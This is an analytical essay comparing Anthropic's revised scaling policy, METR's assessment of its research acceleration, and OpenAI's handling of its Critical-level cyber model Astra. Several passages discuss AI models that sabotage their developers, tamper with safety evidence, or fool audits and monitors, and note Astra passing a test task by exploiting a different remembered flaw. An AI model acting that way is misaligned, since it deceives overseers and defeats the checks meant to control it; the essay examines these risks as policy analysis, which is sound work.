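Anthropic's main justification was that one developer's pause might make the world less safe. The old policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did, but the danger to society comes from all developers together. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

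This is marginal-risk reasoning, which Anthropic had largely ruled out in 2023. It works much better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get help with a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, Anthropic gains little by withholding its own model. But each company that builds a model that acts against its developer adds a separate danger.

In a case with invented figures, Anthropic's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, and a rival's has a 2% chance. The total risk is 2% if Anthropic stops and about 3% if it continues, unless its research, example and lobbying make the rival more careful. They would have to halve the rival's risk, to about 1%, just to offset the risk Anthropic adds. That may be possible, and Anthropic would also count the benefits of its models, but the policy contains no estimate of how much its presence lowers anyone else's risk.

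Anthropic does set some conditions on using the argument. When it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must publish the comparison and explain how much it influenced the decision. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. And it commits to acknowledging large risks from its own models even if it thinks they add little to the total. These duties make Anthropic explain its decisions, which matters if somebody is in a position to object, but they don't limit how large a risk it may decide to take.

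### The two columns

In version 3.4, the table that sets Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations comes to roughly this:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
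| AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise governments on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| AI that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage them | Publish what it knows about the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
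| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical development work; assess alignment; improve its search for jailbreaks; publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models' goals, probably with security near Level 4 |

Anthropic's confidence that it can meet its own recommendations varies by row. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously for known weapons and for sabotage, though it gives no guarantee, and it states no such expectation for new weapons. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, and it declines to guarantee the safety of "AI this advanced".

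The two rows without that expectation are also the two in which Anthropic recommends Level 4 security. Level 4 on RAND's scale should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies, as opposed to the few they treat as a top priority. In 2023, Anthropic envisioned similar security for ASL-4. It now recommends such security to everyone, but its own plan for the highest tier is to complete "moonshot" research projects into unconventional ways to reach it, which it could do without becoming secure.

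There is a decent reason to treat this kind of security as a joint problem. A developer needs protection from the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety agreement, so the more countries and companies join one, the fewer attackers each developer has to keep out. Anthropic says explicitly that parties to such a regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. But this shows only that cooperation would make the safeguard easier to provide. Until then, developers still face those attackers, and their weights need more protection than they would under an agreement.

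Anthropic also expects threats from insiders. At the highest tier, it recommends that a developer be able to prevent even its chief executive and most privileged engineers from misusing a model or secretly modifying it. This goes well beyond ASL-3 after version 2.2, which excludes sophisticated insiders.

### From lists of controls to a "strong argument"

The recommendations call for arguments because Anthropic had come to distrust lists of specific measures. It had begun moving this way in version 2.0, when it replaced many specific ASL-3 measures with descriptions of what the measures had to achieve. If a list requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, a company can comply fully while a thief gets in by a route that nobody considered when writing the list. A company that must argue that theft is unlikely has to consider such routes, and it may choose a better measure than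 anyone had thought of when the policy was written.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can check whether two people approved a copy much more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, ideally under national regulation, decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary schemes in the meantime.

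Critics in 2023 asked for outside judges. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly meets that request with outside reviewers, who can comment on Anthropic's arguments but not reject them. They may finish after the company has made its decision. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, a power Anthropic added in April 2026.

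Anthropic's demands at the top tier are nevertheless more thoughtful than anything it had written before. It warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind a safety argument, and that a deceptive system could have tampered with the evidence. It therefore says a developer should meet very high standards of proof and consider whether much of its evidence is suspect. The new policy describes what safety would require better than earlier versions did, and is weaker only in what Anthropic commits to do about it.

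### Public goals in place of requirements

Anthropic hopes that its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals with target dates, will pressure it as the old requirements did. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable, promises to publicly grade its progress, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has missed it.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards. The method was meant to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for discovering flaws. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

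So a company can do useful work without a hard requirement. But Anthropic had chosen a goal that it was moderately confident of reaching, already had a technical route in mind, and judged the result itself. Missing the goal would not have obliged it to hold back a model. The classifiers that Anthropic counts as the old policy's success came from a requirement it had to meet before launching, so they are rather weak evidence that goals work when a company can miss them and still launch.

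### What Appendix A leaves uncovered

In an appendix about competitors, the policy retains some promises to delay Anthropic's work. The two strongest apply to "highly capable" models, those past the automated R&D threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so these promises are now relevant.

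Suppose first that Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. This is a real pause condition, but it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor caught up, Anthropic could resume without having made any progress on the safety problem.

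In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument for that model's safety. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk and to delay its work until it does. The condition fails if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument.

In the last scenario, a competitor adopts a single safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

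In the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, it and a rival have equally capable models, both past the highest threshold, and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument for its own model. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, the second because its competitors aren't all safe, and the third because the rival has no superior safeguard to copy.

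Anthropic would still have the measures in its own column of the table, including the ASL-3 protections, and the goals in its roadmap. It would have to publish its reasoning and, if the comparison with the rival played a major role, get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it added a clarification to this effect in version 3.1, five weeks after version 3.0. It sets no conditions under which considering a pause must lead to one, and therefore none for ending a pause.

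Uncertainty widens the gap, because the promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence about what competitors have built and how well they protect it. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. A company unsure whether it leads by a year or by a month would therefore have to rely on its own judgement.

Anthropic might use that judgement well. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Anthropic was willing to accept what Amodei called "costly delays" while competitors kept working. However, he described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger,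 and a delay of known length is easier to accept than one that lasts until somebody solves a hard problem. In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He hoped to formalise the voluntary steps over time, which would start to fill the gap.

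### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on. He thanked the company for saying in advance that it would not keep them, but he thought the change would make trust and coordination harder among AI companies and between companies and governments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

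Anthropic could always amend the old policy, which it had called a living document. But it had also called the policy a public commitment, and when it replaced the policy, it described the old version as having "committed" it to safeguards regardless of what others did. The policy was thus a commitment that Anthropic was free to repeal, and it did so openly, before the highest levels applied. That isn't the same as secretly training a model that the policy prohibited. Still, a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it will hold when stopping would hurt the company, and anyone who joined or supported Anthropic because of that promise has a fair complaint.

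Mowshowitz reported that Holden Karnofsky had advocated the change. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky had defended conditional promises to pause. He now thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. He had seen how hard the thresholds were to apply, but leaving a policy's upper levels unspecified is much harder to defend without a duty to stop.

In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz judged version 3.0 on its own terms and called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic could change it at any time, and almost everything depended on what the company considered a strong argument, so readers mostly had to trust the company. He added that if the industry column describes what it takes to keep the world safe, then by Anthropic's own account anything less is not enough. He thought Anthropic should at least follow its own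 recommendations while it was ahead.

He is a little unfair about the commitments, since Anthropic does promise in Appendix A to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. His point about the columns is harder to answer. Anthropic can correctly reply that no company can make the world safe alone, but several of its recommendations concern its own conduct, such as guarding against its own executives, which it can do even if its rivals are careless.

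The dispute was still going in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among his reasons for asking what kind of company Anthropic was. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included supporting California's AI safety law, delaying the Mythos model and blocking biology requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz agreed that the company had given up a good deal by making these decisions. They are good evidence of how its present leaders use their discretion, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under other leaders, or if it had to stop for years while a careless rival went on.

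## Anthropic's automated-research threshold, its highest, is reached

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated R&D threshold, the last one in its policy. The disclosure appeared in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. Less than nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, so whether to stop was now at its discretion. In a report dated one day before the disclosure, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows the company to meet the threshold before any single model does.

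### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic says AI reaches the threshold when it can take over, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests its models only on AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess than other fields. Faster AI research could also very quickly bring about all the other dangers the policy covers.

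One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this, according to Zinner. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 had scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But a score like this doesn't show how much of a research department the model could run.

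The other way to reach the threshold is through what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double each of two baseline rates. One is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and the other is the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

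Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". These gains compound, so two such years would give an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress means achieving roughly that much in one year.

This is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. In the same example, suppose AI helps researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in one, while computing power still grows threefold. Algorithms become 9 times as efficient, so the total scale-up is 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the baseline rate. To reach 81-fold without faster growth in computing power, researchers would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling the inputs doesn't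 necessarily double the progress, so even doubling algorithmic progress may take more than twice the research effort.

The policy needs the acceleration test because AI could start to improve dangerously fast while people are still running the research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation and for relying on a staff survey that METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

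### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders struggle to measure a developer's pace because they see only its released models. Anthropic therefore invited METR to examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

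In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can check. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

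METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody has shown that the index tracks effective scale-up exactly, but if it does, a year that would have brought 9-fold scale-up at the old rate would bring about 65-fold at the new rate, with an interval of 27-fold to about 470-fold.

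Even this interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it reflects doubt about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for that gap. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

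Infobae explained in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-fold rate Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models. With only the released models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased models ruled this out. They do make a lasting change more plausible, but if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, the later speed-up will look larger than it is.

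There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, and weaker evidence that it has doubled its pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, which helps METR's credibility, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

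One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried many more with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

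METR gave the polls very little weight. Employees had answered them casually, and making one employee twelve times as productive doesn't make the company's models improve twelve times as fast. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and they may all fail.

People also still directed most of the work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms would halt progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in this finding.

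### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the version that METR published. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts for future models.

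Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

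His argument is serious, because a detailed account of which research methods bring the largest gains would help less careful developers. But it applies much less well to some of the missing material. A rival would learn little about how to build future models from a forecast of how fast they will improve, and outsiders would most need that kind of evidence to judge whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Anthropic could perhaps have published a rounded forecast without the methods behind it.

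Mowshowitz thought METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make in the public report. He suggested that Congress should want to see the full report and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. The full case may be stronger, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, so the hidden pages might not settle the question.

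METR disclosed that it took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. That check would have helped outsiders judge whether safety research was keeping up with capabilities.

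### When Anthropic crossed the threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two. It was less definite in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reported. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

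METR examined this part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low on 15 July, the date the report covered. But it thought Anthropic had publicly understated the acceleration, and it considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

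METR could call the risk low and an early crossing plausible because it treats this threshold as an early warning about how soon the risk will rise. A company can develop AI twice as fast as before while its current models remain too weak to cause a catastrophe, or while people still supervise them well enough to prevent one.

By autumn, the disagreement was about newer models. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the acceleration threshold. The published figures support her view only on a fairly generous reading of the policy.

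Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 19, which is 1.9 times as many. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 9 points, it contributes about 7 and other causes about 2. Without AI, the models would then gain about 12 points a year, so the current rate is only about 1.6 times that. If the threshold is measured against this no-AI rate, and AI's share stays at 80%, the models would need to gain nearly 27 points a year to meet it. Comparing 19 with the fastest past rate could also give a ratio below 1.9, because METR's figure uses the trend over a whole earlier period, and Anthropic may have moved faster for part of it.

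The arithmetic is crude because the effects of AI, hiring and computing power aren't simply additive. The policy is also unclear about how much causes other than AI matter. One condition compares the new rate with what Anthropic would expect without AI, but the next requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A reader who emphasises the second condition could count the whole acceleration, and 1.9 is close enough to two that whether the threshold is met would then depend on the remaining uncertainty.

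Anthropic did not claim to have observed the doubling. Zinner traced how its wording changed over two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October, original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November, first amendment | It had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration in time, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
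| 9 November, report on Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November, second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic said it had made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the safety documents could have missed the determination.

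Anthropic was right to take expected acceleration into account. Test scores show that a company has sped up only after it has trained and tested the models that arrived faster, and by then it is already working on their successors. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration before, and waiting for a clear doubling in the scores would have repeated the mistake. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. METR could compare its own estimate of past progress with Anthropic's data, while checking an expectation requires the forecasts, which Anthropic had removed from METR's report.

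### What Anthropic must now do

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. It makes the company's plans for the highest tier relevant, and several of these aim to show people what is happening inside the company. Anthropic warned investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility" into some processes, to the point where people find them difficult to understand and control.

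Anthropic therefore plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It will collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from its published principles for Claude, and worrying behaviour by insiders, both staff and AI systems. This is a sensible precaution, but if the monitoring model shares a flaw with the models it monitors, it may miss the most important behaviour. Anthropic has itself warned about tampered evidence, so it can hardly rely on AI monitoring alone.

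Anthropic will also examine Claude's behaviour and tendencies in systematic alignment assessments, using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and deliberate attempts to fool the company's auditing methods. Testing the audit is an improvement on testing only the model, because a clean result means little if a deceptive system would also have passed. However, the plan does not specify any result that would oblige Anthropic to withhold a model.

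Anthropic must publish risk reports on all this work and submit them to at least one disinterested outside expert for review. METR's review of the August report, for example, corrected the impression the public version had given, but it appeared in November, after Anthropic had continued for more than two months at what may have been twice its old pace.

The policy is less clear about when some duties begin. Its rules on outside review and its Appendix A promises about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines using the threshold. But acceleration is a property of the company's whole research programme. If Anthropic expects to double its pace and still considers its newest released model below the threshold, the definition doesn't make clear which model, if any, counts as highly capable. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. The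 safest interpretation would apply the duties to every model it uses internally for AI research, since those models produce the acceleration.

The determination leaves Anthropic to decide how quickly to complete these measures and whether to slow down in the meantime. Its table of plans gives no deadlines. The company later delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, but the threshold did not require that delay or determine its length.

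### The Future of Life Institute's condemnation

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement on 18 November, the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut. In it, the institute condemned the company for racing towards recursive self-improvement, which it defined as AI that can build itself. The signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face. They also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

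Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, went further and called Anthropic the company most guilty of taking risks with self-improving AI. He said its leaders warned the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement gave the company its competitive advantage. He asked investors whether the returns were worth risking the lives of the people closest to them.

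METR's findings do little to support the claim that Anthropic is the worst offender, because METR examined only Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI was also reporting strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hoped to have by March 2028. A company that lets an evaluator measure its acceleration will look worse than one whose acceleration nobody has measured, and blaming it on that basis would discourage others from opening their records. Tegmark's account of what Anthropic told investors in private is an allegation. In public, Anthropic told them both that AI was accelerating its research and that the company might lose control of parts of the process.

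The broader criticism is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's leaders believed that this kind of progress could be catastrophic, declared that they had reached the threshold for it, and did not have to stop. Anthropic usually answers by pointing to competition. McCandlish added that Anthropic had arranged METR's assessment months earlier because it expected progress to speed up and wanted outsiders to see it, which is a further reason for caution about reading the acceleration as simply a failure of restraint. Inviting scrutiny is valuable, but it doesn't give METR the power to make Anthropic slow down.

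### Beyond automated AI research

Critics claim that the frameworks don't address what comes after AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's policy partly supports this claim. It defines no later threshold, although its definition of this one includes the prospect of even greater acceleration. The only further thresholds it suggests are earlier or more easily measured ones below the automated R&D threshold, with less demanding safeguards.

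The range above the threshold is very wide. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale-up is 9-fold in an ordinary year, or 729-fold over three years. Three years at double that rate bring about 530,000-fold. A model at the start of that period helps researchers write code and run experiments, while one at the end might design its successors without them. The same row of the policy would apply to both, even though the risks and the available safeguards could be completely different.

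A defender could reply that a threshold sets a minimum, so its requirements still apply to more capable models. The developer of a superintelligent system would still be expected to make the strong argument about its models' goals that Anthropic recommends for this tier. This is a good answer to the objection that the framework doesn't cover such systems at all, but it doesn't explain how to make the argument once people can no longer follow the model's reasoning or check its research.

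OpenAI's requirement to "halt further development" applies to its Critical level for self-improving AI, and Google DeepMind's freedom to decide on safeguards late can also apply to its levels for automated AI research. OpenAI therefore has the clearest duty to stop, while Anthropic explains most fully what a developer should be able to show. None of the three companies describes a separate threshold for the systems that automated research might produce.

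They could add one later, as the incrementalist defence expects, and Anthropic hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. But the acceleration makes that harder. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its policy about every four months on average. If it is now making two years of progress in one, four months bring eight months of progress at the old rate, and its safety staff have half as much time to write the next requirement before a model needs it.

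## OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI similarly ran short of time in August 2026. Its unreleased model Astra seemed to be reaching the Preparedness Framework's top cybersecurity level, Critical, and the company had never said which safeguards a Critical model needs. Within four weeks it chose the safeguards, confirmed the classification and began to release the model.

### What OpenAI had written before Astra

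OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. In version 2, published in April 2025, it removed the levels below High, which had played no practical part in its work, and made nuclear and radiological risks a research category. It also split up the Model Autonomy category. A model's ability to speed up AI research became one of the three tracked areas. Its abilities to work for long periods without direction, and to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, became research categories.

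Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had dropped persuasion from the framework. The first version had a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this did not excuse the company from doing its part. A revision can therefore remove a Critical level as well as fill one in.

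For High models, OpenAI listed the security practices it would require and gave examples of safeguards, with ways to test each one. It also required protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, but only in cybersecurity, one of the three areas.

OpenAI's policy was to halt development of Critical models until the company had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It did not say what that standard was, how it would measure success, or how much remaining risk it would accept. Nor did it say whether "development" included testing the model or using it for safety research. Listing safeguards in writing would not be enough to continue development, though, because OpenAI also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

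The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than the first but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. It objected that OpenAI did not specify a level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework committed the company to little. This is a fair complaint about High and a stronger one about Critical, for which OpenAI gave no example safeguards either.

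OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independence. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not include what the group had recommended. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that July, which OpenAI disputed.

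### The clause about competitors

Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger, but being stronger means very little if the rival has almost none. The most important condition is therefore that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

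Competition can also affect a decision less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether any High or Critical model is safe enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The duty to make a public announcement does not apply to this step. A rival's careless release could therefore make an OpenAI model look acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering a requirement.

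The clause is still stricter than Anthropic's arrangement in one respect. Anthropic's strongest promise to delay stops applying when Anthropic no longer has a clear lead, whereas OpenAI's requirements stay in force until OpenAI has evidence about a particular rival and announces a change. OpenAI does not say whether it could use the clause to lift the halt at Critical. It did not need the clause to release Astra, because it justified the release by claiming that its own safeguards were good enough.

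### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

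Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but the score was weak evidence of its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by using a different published flaw it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers).

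The tests on real software were more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the copy they had tested lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

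Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems and kept Astra at High. OpenAI deserves some credit for taking the stricter view, which slowed it down and restricted its product.

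The tests for Critical are less settled in biology. OpenAI was replacing two of its three tests, one of which contained a label that revealed how many answers were correct. It called the pass marks for the new tests preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four current tests, so OpenAI kept it at High. If a model came close to those marks, the company would have to decide both whether to trust the tests and which safeguards to require.

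### Old and new safeguards

Most of what OpenAI adopted for Astra had already appeared in the 2025 framework as an example or requirement for High models.

| Area | What OpenAI had named in 2025 for High | What it added or tightened for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes, limited internet access, divided networks | Stronger sandboxes; networks designed so that one break-in does not open the way to the internet or other internal systems |
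| Protection of the weights | Encryption and strict access controls | Encryption and tighter access for saved versions of Astra |
| Monitoring inside the company | AI monitors, readable reasoning, review of logged actions | Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools; staff expected to pause an activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes |
| Alignment checks | Attempts to provoke deception and other harmful behaviour | Tests that a model must pass before employees use it, then a period of restricted use |
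| Misuse by customers | Refusal training, jailbreak testing, blocking of dangerous requests | More robust refusals, with a stricter boundary for accounts that appear risky |
| Access | Vetted users and gradual release | Advanced cyber features only for a small group of testers at first |
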